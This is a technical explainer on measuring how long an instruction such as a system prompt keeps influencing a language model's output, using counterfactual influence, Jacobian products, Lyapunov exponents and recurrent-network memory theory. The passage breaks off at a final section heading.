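# Measuring how long instructions persist inside a language model with dynamical stability analysis

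## What does it mean for an instruction to persist in a model?

Dynamical stability analysis is the study of how a small disturbance changes as a system runs, especially whether it dies out or grows. In a language model, the disturbance is an instruction at the start of a long text. The aim is to measure for how many words the instruction keeps affecting what the model writes.

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The model's context is the text it can draw on, including its own reply, and the context window is the most text it can hold. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of text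 the model learned from. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, or about 2,500 pages at its rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

Developers usually open the context with a system prompt, text that sets the model's role and rules, such as answering only in French or never revealing a customer's address. Here, an instruction is any text in the context that someone intends to govern the model's later behaviour. The text remains in the context as the conversation grows, but its influence on the model can weaken. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Kenneth Li and colleagues that models drift from a system prompt within a few rounds of dialogue. *StateWise* (2026) tested the small open model Llama-3.1-8B and found that the share of active constraints the model followed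 fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth.

### Hidden states, attention and the cache

Most current language models are transformers. At each of its several dozen layers, a transformer computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, for every token. Attention lets the hidden state at one position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model derives the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. A rule at the top of the context can therefore affect a reply only if attention carries information from it forward.

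Each layer turns every token's hidden state into a key and a value. It also computes a query from the current token, scores the query against all the keys so far, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The program stores the keys and values in a key-value cache, which grows with every token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* that later tokens never update the old entries. A system prompt's cached entries are therefore the same after a hundred thousand tokens as after ten, but the weight is split among many more entries.

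Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, keep one fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, and overwrite it at every token. A transformer's cache has a separate entry for each token of a thirty-token instruction, whereas a recurrent state holds its trace in the same few numbers as everything that came afterwards. By the time a later question arrives, the update rule has already determined what the state retains.

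### Where an instruction can live

An instruction can survive as a stored record, meaning the original tokens or their cache entries, but the software around a model often edits that record. Anthropic describes chat interfaces that drop the oldest text first, and a feature called compaction that replaces earlier turns with a summary. Agent software may also summarise or discard what happened between steps, so that a long task runs on a short context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes this case from true long-context work. Some systems also delete cache entries to save memory. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that the deletion rules affect some instructions in a prompt much more than others, with severe loss of performance on the worst affected. When an instruction is lost in any of these ways, the edit to the record is enough to explain the loss.

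An instruction can also survive as a difference it makes to the hidden state of the current token or to the recurrent state. And it can survive in the text the model has already written. After a model has written three pages of French, that text is a strong cue to continue in French, even if no trace of the original instruction remains in the hidden states. Xiang calls the hidden state the interior and the generated text the exterior, and says that only the interior is a memory of the network, since anyone can read the text.

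Instructions are separate from the values that training puts into a model's weights, its permanent parameters. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even with an empty system prompt. The measurements described here compare two runs of the same model, one with an instruction and one without. The weights are identical in both runs, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect. A finding that instructions fade after some thousands of tokens would therefore not imply that trained-in values fade too.

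### Present, readable, effective

Saying that an instruction persists can mean that the model can still access it, that an observer can still decode it from the hidden states, or that it still changes the output. These claims are easy to confuse.

Cao and colleagues give useful definitions for a system that reads an endless stream. Their stability horizon is the length of stream over which the model's prediction error stays within a set tolerance. The access horizon is the greatest distance at which changing an old token, while holding an appropriate continuation fixed, can still change the distribution of outputs. The utility horizon is the greatest distance at which old information still supports a stated level of performance on a stated task. (Stability in this sense means steady prediction. It has nothing to do with whether small differences between two runs grow or shrink.)

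Their proof that the horizons can differ uses a stream in which each token depends only on the previous *W* tokens, and a model that predicts it perfectly from those *W* tokens. If the model sees a random symbol and has to recall it *W* + 1 tokens later, it still predicts the stream perfectly, however long the stream runs, but it can only guess the symbol because its memory contains no trace of it.

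The experiment shows the same split in a pretrained model with room for 2,048 cached tokens. One method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens of the stream and the most recent 2,044. After 128,000 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.04 times its early value. But when tested on facts from two windows back, it chose the right answer out of four only 26% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. A version with the full cache stayed above 96%. On a task with three possible decisions, StreamingLLM scored 93% with the evidence half a window back, 83% at the window's edge and 36% at two windows, which is close to chance. Fluent output is therefore very weak evidence that an early instruction is still in force. StreamingLLM does keep the first four tokens of a system prompt at the start of the stream, but four tokens are usually too few to state a rule.

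Access is also hard to disprove, because however many outputs stay unchanged, a different question might have revealed a path from the old token. A single changed output is enough to show that such a path exists. Cao and colleagues therefore treat their experiments as lower bounds on access.

Decoding usually relies on a probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states to recover a piece of information. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, with and without negation. The probes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models (models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant) did not use this information in their answers.

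Robot controllers show a related failure. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that encode which object the operator has named but then reach for the one they favoured in training. They explain this as competition between a signal from the instruction and a signal from habit. Amplifying the instruction's signal, without retraining, raised one model's success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. If something similar happens in language models, an instruction may fail because a competing signal has grown stronger while the instruction's own trace stays steady, and measuring only the trace's decay rate would not detect this.

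The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that induce a task when added to a hidden state, even though applying the model's own output layer to that state doesn't reveal the task. In five of ten such cases, a more flexible, nonlinear probe did find the information, so "not decodable" only means that a particular decoder failed to find it.

The clearest evidence on natural-language instructions to chat models comes from Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. They gave seven models a lasting constraint, let the conversation run on, and then split it into two branches with the same history. One branch asked the model to restate the constraint, and the other set the next task. In 88.6% of the failures, the model restated the constraint correctly in the first branch but broke it in the second. The instruction was therefore still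 accessible to the model, and how far back an instruction appears to work depends on whether one tests recall or compliance.

### Counterfactual influence and the persistence horizon

A measurement needs something more exact than "works". Run the model twice, once with the instruction and once with another instruction or none, and put the same text after both. The counterfactual influence is the difference between the two runs. One can take it between hidden states, where Xiang calls it the prompt offset, or between the probabilities of the next token. For the latter a convenient measure is the total variation distance:

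D(t) = ½ Σ | p(w) − p′(w) |

Here p(w) is the probability of token w with the instruction, p′(w) is its probability without it, *t* is the number of tokens since the instruction, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is 0 when the instruction makes no difference and 1 when the two runs share no possible next token. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two runs assign to any set of tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also symmetric and bounded, and finds that in the high-divergence cases it inspected, twenty tokens account for more than 90% of the total. Because this kind of influence is uneven, it makes sense to look for it where the instruction is relevant to the next word, such as at the opening of a reply.

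The persistence horizon is the number of tokens after which the influence, averaged over many continuations, falls below a stated threshold and stays there. Suppose the instruction is "answer in French", and the same English text fills the gap between it and the next question. The figures below are invented, and they divide the possible openings of the reply into only two groups, French and everything else, so we can calculate the influence by subtraction.

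| Tokens since the instruction | Chance of French, with instruction | Chance of French, without | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The horizon lies between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens with a threshold of 0.10, and between 100 and 1,000 with a threshold of 0.50. There is no single correct threshold, so a horizon means little unless its threshold is reported with it. The horizon also depends on the baseline, which is how often the model would reply in French without the instruction. If the user had been writing in French, the model might reply in French with probability 0.90 without the instruction and 0.97 with it. The influence would then be 0.07, below both thresholds from the start, even though nearly every reply follows the instruction.

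A shift in probability also doesn't have to change the reply. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that in systems that always pick the most likely token, removing a piece of context can measurably change the probabilities while leaving the same token most likely. If the answer does change in such a system, the probabilities must have changed too.

*Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring a persistence horizon. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote poems on 1,089 topics, then was given the same poems after a request to rate a poem instead of write one. The study compared the probability the model gave each token of the poem under the two requests. The gap between the two probabilities shrank along the poem. Between tokens 10 and 100 it roughly followed 0.0427 × e^(−0.0083*t*) + 0.0016, so the part that fades halves about every 84 tokens.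 On that curve the gap would drop below 0.005 after about 305 tokens, three times as far as anyone measured. But the horizon also depends on the floor, the constant that the gap decays to. The data allow a floor anywhere from zero to 0.0165, and a floor above 0.005 would make the horizon infinite. In two of the five models tested, the gap never shrank to the size that merely rewording the request produces.

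### The same text, or the model's own

The discussion so far assumes a shared continuation, meaning that the same text follows both prompts. In ordinary use, the model writes its own continuation (free generation), and the two protocols can give opposite results.

In the last row of the table, the instruction's influence was 0.05 after both runs read the same 10,000 tokens of English. The result changes if the model writes those 10,000 tokens itself. With the instruction, it writes French, and the chance that the next sentence is French might be 0.95. Without the instruction, it writes English, and the chance might be 0.02, which leaves a gap of 0.93. If both runs instead read the same French text, the chances might be 0.95 and 0.94. So when the model writes its own text, almost all of the instruction's effect comes through that text, and almost none through the hidden state.

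A shared continuation is therefore the right way to measure what the model itself retains. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) also fixes the response, because different prompts otherwise lead to different earlier words, whose effect gets mixed up with that of the prompt. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) notes that the same words still produce different hidden states under different prompts, and the method aims to measure those differences.

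Free generation is the right way to test whether a deployed model will obey an instruction. Xiang gave two small Qwen chat models the system prompt "answer only in French" and let each write 2,048 tokens. The model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed in French throughout in 31% of samples, and the model with 1.5 billion did so in 84%. These compliance rates do not separate the effect of what the hidden state retained from the effect of the French text already written.

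The switch from one regime to the other can be abrupt. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), the hidden states of two slightly different runs of a model grew closer as long as both runs produced the same tokens, but the distance between them jumped once a single token differed. Measurements taken only before the tokens differed would have wrongly suggested that the difference was dying out.

The proposal is to measure a decay rate inside the model and use it to predict when the instruction will fail. The rate measures how quickly a small difference between two runs shrinks with each token, and its long-run average is called a Lyapunov exponent. If every token removes the same fraction of the difference, and the difference never levels off, you can calculate the persistence horizon from the rate, the starting size and the threshold without running the model that far. The horizon marks the point where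 the model stops obeying only if the difference in hidden states tracks the difference in next-token probabilities, and those probabilities track what the model does.

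## How are Jacobian products and Lyapunov exponents turned into a memory time?

To get a decay rate, we first need a rule that takes the model's state at one token to its state at the next. Write the rule as

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

where h(t) is the state after token *t*, a list of numbers, and x(t) is the token that arrives at that step. This is a discrete dynamical system with input. It is discrete because time moves in whole steps, and x(t) is an input because it comes from outside the state. A recurrent network fits the rule directly, with the recurrent state as h. A transformer's memory grows with every token, so choosing its h takes more care.

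*Chaos in reason* distinguishes horizontal from vertical trajectories. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's hidden state from one generation step to the next at a fixed layer, while a vertical one follows a single token's hidden state up through the layers. Only a rate along the horizontal trajectory can give a memory time in tokens, because a vertical rate describes how a disturbance changes while the model computes one token.

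### The Jacobian and its products

Suppose two runs with slightly different states read the same token. If their states differ by δ(t−1) before the token, they differ by approximately J(t)δ(t−1) afterwards. J(t) is the Jacobian, a square table of derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much the *i*-th number of the new state changes per unit change in the *j*-th number of the old one.

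If a network's state is a single number, its Jacobian is too. An example is the network h(t) = tanh(1.5 h(t−1) + x(t)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the state between −1 and 1. Its Jacobian is the derivative of h(t) with respect to h(t−1), which is 1.5 × (1 − h(t)²). If the new state is 0.8, the derivative is 0.54, so a difference of 0.010 between the two runs shrinks to about 0.0054.

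Over many tokens the Jacobians multiply, with the latest on the left:

δ(t) ≈ J(t) J(t−1) … J(1) δ(0) = H(t) δ(0)

The Jacobian product H(t) converts a small difference at the end of the prompt into the difference *t* tokens later. It is accurate only while the difference stays small.

A large matrix usually stretches some directions and shrinks others. All possible starting differences of length 1 form a sphere, which H(t) turns into an ellipsoid. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values of H(t), written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. The largest, σ₁, is the greatest factor by which any small starting difference could have grown.

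The eigenvalues of a single Jacobian are easier to compute than Lyapunov exponents, but they describe what would happen if the same matrix acted at every step. In a real text the matrix changes with each token, and one token may shrink a direction that the next stretches. The two measurements can still agree. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, found that the slow directions in the one-step Jacobian also appeared in the long-run rates.

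### From stretching factors to exponents

A Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of one of these half-axes. Heinsen and Kozachkov (2025), in *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation*, define the exponents as

λᵢ = limit, as *t* grows without bound, of (1/t) ln σᵢ(H(t))

The state has as many exponents as it has numbers, and the full list is called the Lyapunov spectrum. An exponent of −0.105 means that a difference keeps about 90% of its size at each token, since e^(−0.105) is about 0.90. All small differences eventually die out if the largest exponent, λ₁, is negative, while almost all of them grow if it is positive, which is the usual sign of chaos. Stopping at a finite *t* instead of taking the limit gives a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the only kind that can be computed from a finite text.

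The definition takes the difference to be infinitesimal before letting time go to infinity. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott explain why this order matters in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020). If a system's states stay within bounds, a difference of finite size can't grow forever, so its average growth rate over infinite time would be zero even if the system were chaotic.

Because the Lyapunov exponent averages logarithms, it describes a typical continuation, and a persistence horizon based on influence averaged over continuations can be much longer. Suppose each token multiplies the difference by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal odds. A typical text contains about as many of one as of the other, so the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.75 every two tokens. The exponent is −0.144, and about 6% of the difference typically remains after 20 tokens. But the average over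 all possible texts stays at its starting value, because the difference becomes very large in a few texts with many 1.5s. The gap between the two horizons is widest when the effect of each token varies a lot.

### What Oseledets' theorem guarantees

The average rate might not settle to a limit as the text goes on, or the limit might differ between starting points. Oseledets' multiplicative ergodic theorem, from the 1960s, rules out both problems under certain conditions. It is the analogue of the law of large numbers for products of matrices. *Notes on the Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem* (Filip, 2017) introduces it with an example in which repeated coin flips determine which of two fixed matrices to apply next. The law of large numbers gives the share of heads, and the theorem describes the resulting product.

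The three conditions apply to the process that produces the matrices. Its statistics must not change over time. It must be ergodic, meaning that it doesn't split into separate regimes, so one long run samples everything the process does. Finally, the matrices must not stretch vectors too much, in the sense that the logarithm of the largest stretch, counted as zero when a matrix only shrinks vectors, must have a finite average.

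If these conditions hold, the exponents exist and have the same values for almost every starting point. In the long run, every nonzero starting difference grows or shrinks at one of these rates. For almost all differences the rate is λ₁, because any component in the leading direction, however small, eventually dominates the rest. Differences without such a component form a smaller subspace and grow or shrink at the rate λ₂ or a lower exponent. The same pattern repeats within that subspace, which gives a nested series of subspaces.

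"Almost every" means that exceptions exist but have probability zero. *Discontinuity of Lyapunov exponents vs Entropy for smooth surface diffeomorphisms* (2026) describes systems in which ordinary averages converge from every starting point, but for some choices of matrices, the matrix limit fails at some of those points.

Negative exponents alone don't guarantee that small but finite differences die out in the original nonlinear system. As *Hyperbolic Dynamical Systems* (2008) recounts, Lyapunov proved that such differences do die out under an extra condition called regularity, which is hard to check in specific cases. Oseledets' theorem shows that regularity holds with probability one for a very wide class of random matrix processes.

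Conversations may not meet these conditions. A user might discuss a holiday for twenty turns and then paste in ten thousand lines of code, and the two parts need not have the same statistics. The theorem also gives no convergence time for the averages, and context windows are finite. The practical substitute is to average finite-time exponents over many texts of one kind. Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022) did this for trained recurrent networks in *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*. They fed in fixed-length sequences from a validation set, used input-dependent Jacobians, and reported the mean spectrum. A spectrum computed this way depends on both the network and the kind of input.

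### Computing the spectrum

Multiplying all the Jacobians together and taking the singular values at the end fails over many steps because the numbers become too small or too large to represent accurately. For example, a direction that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step falls to about 10⁻³⁸ of its original size after 830 steps, which is roughly the smallest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic represents at full precision.

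The other failure comes sooner. After 140 steps, the faster-shrinking direction is more than ten million times smaller than the slower one. Because 32-bit numbers hold only about seven significant digits, rounding errors in the larger part exceed the smaller part. The columns of the product then all point in almost the same direction, and only the largest exponent can be recovered.

The standard algorithm avoids both problems by measuring the stretching a little at a time:

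1. Run the model on the text until its state has settled into its usual range, and choose a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Read the next token, compute the Jacobian J at the current state, and multiply to get JQ. The vectors now have new lengths and are no longer perpendicular.
3. Split JQ into a new set of perpendicular unit vectors and a triangular matrix R that records what happened to the old set. This step is the QR decomposition.
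4. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total, one total per vector.
5. Replace Q with the new set and return to step 2. At the end, divide each total by the number of tokens.

The results are the exponents, from largest to smallest. The first diagonal entry of R is the factor by which the first vector stretched. The second is the same factor for the second vector, after removing any part that lies along the first. Their product is therefore the factor by which the area of the parallelogram spanned by the two vectors grew. In the long run that area grows at the rate λ₁ + λ₂, so subtracting λ₁ leaves λ₂. The remaining exponents follow in the same way from the volumes spanned by three or more vectors.

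QR doesn't have to be run after every token, as long as the vectors don't come too close to lining up between runs. Engelken and colleagues show that the safe interval is inversely proportional to the gap between the largest and smallest exponents computed. When the interval was too long, their computed spectrum flattened, starting with the most negative exponents. They also discard the start of the run, because the vectors take time to line up with the system's own directions.

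If a network's state has 4,096 numbers, its Jacobian J has almost 17 million entries, and it changes with each token. But the algorithm only needs the product of J and a vector. Automatic differentiation, the software that also computes gradients for training, can calculate this Jacobian-vector product without building J, using a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary step. One can also approximate the product by nudging the state slightly along the vector, running the step again, and dividing the change in the result by the size of the nudge. Ten vectors are enough for the ten largest exponents, which matter most for long memory because they belong to the differences that fade most slowly.

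Each rescaling depends on the result of the last, so the computer has to work through the text in order. Heinsen and Kozachkov avoid this by storing the logarithms of numbers instead of the numbers themselves. With this format, they multiplied random matrices for a million steps, a calculation that failed early in ordinary arithmetic. They then estimated spectra by computing many steps in parallel, resetting the vectors only when those vectors nearly lined up. On systems from fields including astrophysics and climatology, this method was accurate and orders of magnitude faster than working step by step.

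### Two runs under the same text

The Jacobians in the product depend on the tokens the model reads, so different texts can give different exponents. A conditional Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two copies of a system converge or separate while both receive the same input. Physicists introduced the idea in the early 1990s to find out when a system's response to an outside signal comes to depend on that signal alone.

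When the same text follows two different prompts, the prompts supply different starting states and the text is the shared input. *Reservoir Computing with Generalized Readout based on Generalized Synchronization* (2024) says a recurrent network has the echo state property if the distance between two different starting states goes to zero when both receive the same input sequence. By the criterion in *Invertible generalized synchronization* (2018), the input determines the state if the largest conditional Lyapunov exponent is negative, and doesn't determine it uniquely if the exponent is zero or positive. For a language model, a negative exponent would mean that the state eventually depends only on the shared text and not on the prompt before it.

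An undriven system, which receives no input, can behave quite differently. With x(t) = 0 at every step, the one-number network settles at about 0.86 if it starts above zero and about −0.86 if it starts below, so its final state permanently records the sign of its starting state. With a constant input of 1, every starting state leads to about 0.99, and near that point the difference between two runs shrinks about 24-fold at each step. An undriven test would therefore greatly overestimate how long the network's memory lasts when it receives this input.

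In larger networks, the exponents have to be computed with the input in place, because there is no simple way to convert an exponent computed without input into one computed with it. In the random networks that Engelken and colleagues studied, fluctuating input lowered the largest exponent, and strong enough input removed the chaos. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a constant input could make some stable gated networks chaotic.

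When a model generates text freely, its state also affects its next input. *Chaos in reason* models this as a closed loop, in which the next state depends only on the current one, so the exponents describe the combined effect of the state and the text.

*Conditional Lyapunov Exponent Criteria in terms of Ergodic Theory* (2017) points out that Oseledets' theorem also covers conditional exponents if the input and the driven system together are ergodic. But a negative exponent guarantees only that nearby states converge. *Consistency in the driven butterfly* shows that a driven system can have several stable responses to the same signal, and its starting state determines which one it follows. Engelken and colleagues cite a theorem that randomly driven systems with a negative largest exponent do forget their starting states under some further conditions, but the theorem doesn't give a time for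 this. They note that the eventual forgetting may have no practical relevance if the transient is very long.

### The horizon and the half-life

If a difference starts at size d₀ and changes at a constant rate λ, its size after *t* tokens is

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

When λ is negative, the difference eventually falls to any threshold ε smaller than d₀. Setting d(t) = ε and taking logarithms gives the persistence horizon:

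t = ln(d₀/ε) / |λ|

The half-life is the memory time when ε is half of d₀, so it equals ln 2 / |λ|, or about 0.693 / |λ|. The half-life of 84 tokens in the poem experiment by Marklová and colleagues comes from this formula with λ = −0.0083.

| Exponent per token | Half-life in tokens | Tokens until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7 | 46 |
| −0.01 | 69 | 461 |
| −0.001 | 693 | 4,605 |
| −0.0001 | 6,931 | 46,052 |

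Making the threshold ten times stricter adds only about 3.3 half-lives to the horizon. The rate has a much larger effect. An error of 0.0005 hardly matters if the exponent is −0.1, but if the exponent is −0.001, the same error puts the horizon anywhere between about 3,100 and 9,200 tokens.

Long memories are therefore the hardest to measure. Suppose the true exponent is −0.001, and the logarithm of the stretching varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 10,000 tokens, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.001, as large as the rate itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes a million tokens, such as a hundred texts of 10,000 tokens each. Even if the rate were known exactly, it would be a poor guide to any one conversation in this example. By token 4,605, where the formula predicts that 1% of the difference remains, the difference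 would have vanished in some texts and grown well beyond its starting size in others.

The formula also works only if the estimated decay rate converges to a nonzero constant. If a difference decays as a power of *t*, as Xiang found in transformers, the estimated exponent approaches zero as the text gets longer, and no single value of λ gives the right horizon.

### Growth before decay

Even a steady system with only negative exponents can break the formula. Consider a state of two numbers with the same Jacobian at every step:

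- first row: 0.9, 1
- second row: 0, 0.8

At each step, the new first number is the old second number plus 0.9 times the old first number, and the new second number is 0.8 times the old second number. The exponents are ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.8 = −0.223. By the formula, a difference that follows the leading exponent falls to 1% of its starting size after about 44 steps.

If the initial difference is 1 in the second number and 0 in the first, then after *t* steps it is 10 × (0.9ᵗ − 0.8ᵗ) in the first number and 0.8ᵗ in the second.

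| Step | First number | Second number | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 0.51 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 0.26 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 0.11 | 2.42 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 44 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 66 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The difference grows about 2.7-fold by step 6 and doesn't return to its original size until step 21. It is down to almost 10% of that size at step 44 and reaches 1% after about 66 steps.

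The difference grows at first because the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions it scales without rotating, are less than six degrees apart. A difference along (1, 0) shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, and one along (1, −0.1) by a factor of 0.8. The starting difference (0, 1) equals 10 × (1, 0) minus 10 × (1, −0.1), two long vectors that almost cancel. The second shrinks faster, so they cancel less completely and the total difference temporarily grows. This increase is called transient growth, and a matrix without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors is called non-normal. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, no such cancellation could occur, and every difference would shrink from the first step because both factors are below 1.

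Once the fast part has gone, the remaining difference is close to 10 × 0.9ᵗ. The horizon formula needs that factor of 10 inside the logarithm:

t = ln(10 d₀/ε) / |λ₁|

This adds about 22 steps to the original 44. In a system with the same matrix shape but a leading exponent of −0.001, a factor of 10 would add 2,300 tokens. The exponent doesn't include this factor, so two models with identical spectra can keep an instruction for very different lengths of time.

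Whether a finite-time exponent shows the growth also depends on how it is computed. After six steps the largest singular value of the product is 2.76, which gives a finite-time exponent of +0.17, so a short measurement would suggest that differences grow. The QR algorithm, started from the two coordinate axes in order, returns −0.105 and −0.223 at every step and shows no growth. All the growth comes from the 1 in the corner of the matrix. In the QR decomposition this is an off-diagonal entry of R, which describes shearing, as Engelken and colleagues explain, and the averages use only the diagonal entries. Discarding the initial transient makes sense when estimating a long-run rate, but it leaves out the first tokens after an instruction, which are part of the time the instruction persists.

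Transient growth also depends on units. Recording the second number in units a tenth as large makes its values ten times bigger and changes the 1 in the matrix to 0.1. A unit difference in the second number then shrinks from the start and reaches 1% at step 44, but the exponents stay the same. A threshold on hidden states therefore needs a meaningful scale, and Xiang sets this scale by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation across different continuations.

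Some evidence suggests that trained models have Jacobians of this kind. *Chaos in reason* cites an analysis of large production models that found non-normal Jacobians in the early layers and, in the late layers, nearly symmetric ones, which have perpendicular directions. But those Jacobians describe how changes carry from layer to layer, so they don't show how much transient growth occurs from token to token.

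### Following one instruction

The largest singular value covers the worst case, a difference in whichever direction happens to grow the most. A real instruction produces one particular difference, and that difference may fade much sooner. In the two-number system, a unit difference along each of three directions has its own horizon:

| Starting direction | Greatest length reached | Steps until 1% remains |
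|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.1), scaled to length 1 | 1 | 21 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 44 |
| (0, 1) | 2.71 | 66 |

To track one instruction, we start from the prompt offset at the end of two prompts, one with the instruction and one with a neutral sentence in its place. The offset's length is d₀, and its direction is the starting vector. We then feed in the shared continuation and carry the vector forward with one Jacobian-vector product per token. At each token, we record the logarithm of the factor by which the vector's length changes, then scale the vector back to length 1. Heinsen and Kozachkov describe the same procedure for the largest exponent, but with an arbitrary starting vector. Adding the logarithms recorded up to a given token to ln d₀ gives the logarithm of the predicted difference at that token, including any early growth.

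After enough tokens, the average rate for almost any instruction approaches λ₁, but the instruction's effect may have faded long before then. Suppose the starting difference lies along (1, −0.1), except for a stray component along (1, 0) that is a thousandth as large. The stray component takes about 59 steps to become as large as the rest, and by then the whole difference is a few millionths of its original size. For a threshold of 1%, the relevant rate is therefore −0.223, even though the long-run exponent is −0.105.

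The horizon also depends on how the model uses the state. If the output depends only on the second number, the effect of a starting difference along (0, 1) falls to 1% of its initial size after 21 steps. If the output depends only on the first number, the effect of the same difference is zero at step 0, peaks at step 6, and stays above 0.01 until step 66. The instruction's effect on a particular output, such as the log-probability of a French opening word, can be estimated by multiplying the predicted difference by the gradient of that output with respect to the state. This leaves out any part of the difference that the output doesn't use.

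The two runs also provide a check on the linear approximation, because subtracting their states at each token gives the true difference. If the instruction changes the state by a small enough amount for the approximation to hold, the predicted and true curves should agree.

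## What does stability say about memory in recurrent networks?

Researchers developed most of these methods on recurrent networks, which were the standard neural language models before transformers. Some of the older studies therefore tracked how a network's state changed as it read real text word by word.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. If the loss arises at token *t*, the training program has to work out how a small change in the state at token 0 would have altered it. By the chain rule, the answer is

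g(0) = H(t)ᵀ g(t)

where g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at token *t*, and H(t)ᵀ is the Jacobian product with its rows and columns swapped. The swap leaves the singular values unchanged, so gradients travelling backward shrink or grow at the same rates as disturbances travelling forward. At an exponent of −0.1, less than 0.005% of the gradient survives 100 tokens, and it is said to vanish. At +0.1 it grows about 22,000-fold, and it explodes.

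A network that forgets an early word therefore also gets almost no training signal for remembering it. Engelken and colleagues recommend starting training from networks with many exponents close to zero. They also predict that a network that has learned long dependencies will have some exponents close to zero.

### Random networks and chaos

The main calculations concern untrained networks with random connections. Each unit's activity decays with a fixed time constant while the unit receives a weighted sum of the other units' outputs, and *g* sets the connection strength. Without external input, activity dies out if *g* is below 1. The exponents then lie between −(1 + *g*) and *g* − 1 per time constant, so at *g* = 0.9 the slowest direction has an exponent of −0.1 and a half-life of about seven time constants.

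Above *g* = 1, large networks become chaotic. Even then, perturbations shrink in most directions, and the set of states the network visits has a dimension less than a tenth of the number of units. The spectrum keeps the same shape as the network grows, so a larger random network has more slow directions, but they are no slower than those in a smaller network.

Unlike decay, chaos destroys a memory without removing the difference between two runs. Just above *g* = 1, the largest exponent is roughly (*g* − 1)²/2, or 0.02 at *g* = 1.2. At that rate, a difference one thousandth the width of the network's activity grows to the full width in about 350 time constants, then stops growing. Any noise in the state grows just as fast, so the difference can no longer be used to tell which instruction caused it. A persistence horizon based only on the distance between hidden states would be infinite, even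 though the instruction can no longer be recovered.

Strong fluctuating input suppresses the chaos for two reasons. It pushes more units into the flat part of the tanh curve, where a change in activity barely alters the output. It also makes successive Jacobians less alike, so each step is less likely to stretch the same directions as the one before. The network still loses early input, but through decay instead of chaos. As the input gets stronger, all the exponents approach −1 per time constant, a rate at which the trace of early input has a half-life of 0.69 time constants.

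### Gates and slow directions

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, uses gates to slow the forgetting. Each of its memory cells follows the rule

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) c̃(t)

where c̃(t) is new content, i(t) controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate f(t) is the fraction of the old content that stays. If we ignore the gates' own dependence on the state, the derivative of the new cell with respect to the old one is just f(t). A forget gate held at 0.99 gives an exponent of −0.01 and a half-life of 69 tokens.

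When Engelken and colleagues pushed the forget gates of random LSTMs towards 1, the upper half of the spectrum moved towards zero and the lower half dropped to very negative values. The change therefore preserved some directions but erased others faster.

A network without gates usually needs finely tuned weights to have exponents near zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that gates remove this requirement. In the limit where their update gate is either fully open or fully closed, any connection strength from 2 to about 6.2 in their units leaves the network on the border between decay and growth. They then gave a short input to a network with a nearly on-off gate. The trace of an input along a slow direction lasted long after the input ended, while input in other directions faded quickly.

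Gates can also erase a memory. In the same model, briefly closing the output gate resets the state to zero, and the network can learn which inputs or internal states should trigger the reset. An average decay rate hides these resets. Suppose a direction keeps 99.99% of its size at each of 10,000 tokens, except for one token that cuts it to a millionth. The average exponent is about −0.0015, which corresponds to a steady decline with a half-life of roughly 470 tokens, but most of the loss happens at that one token. State-space language models have similar gates.

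### How well spectra track performance

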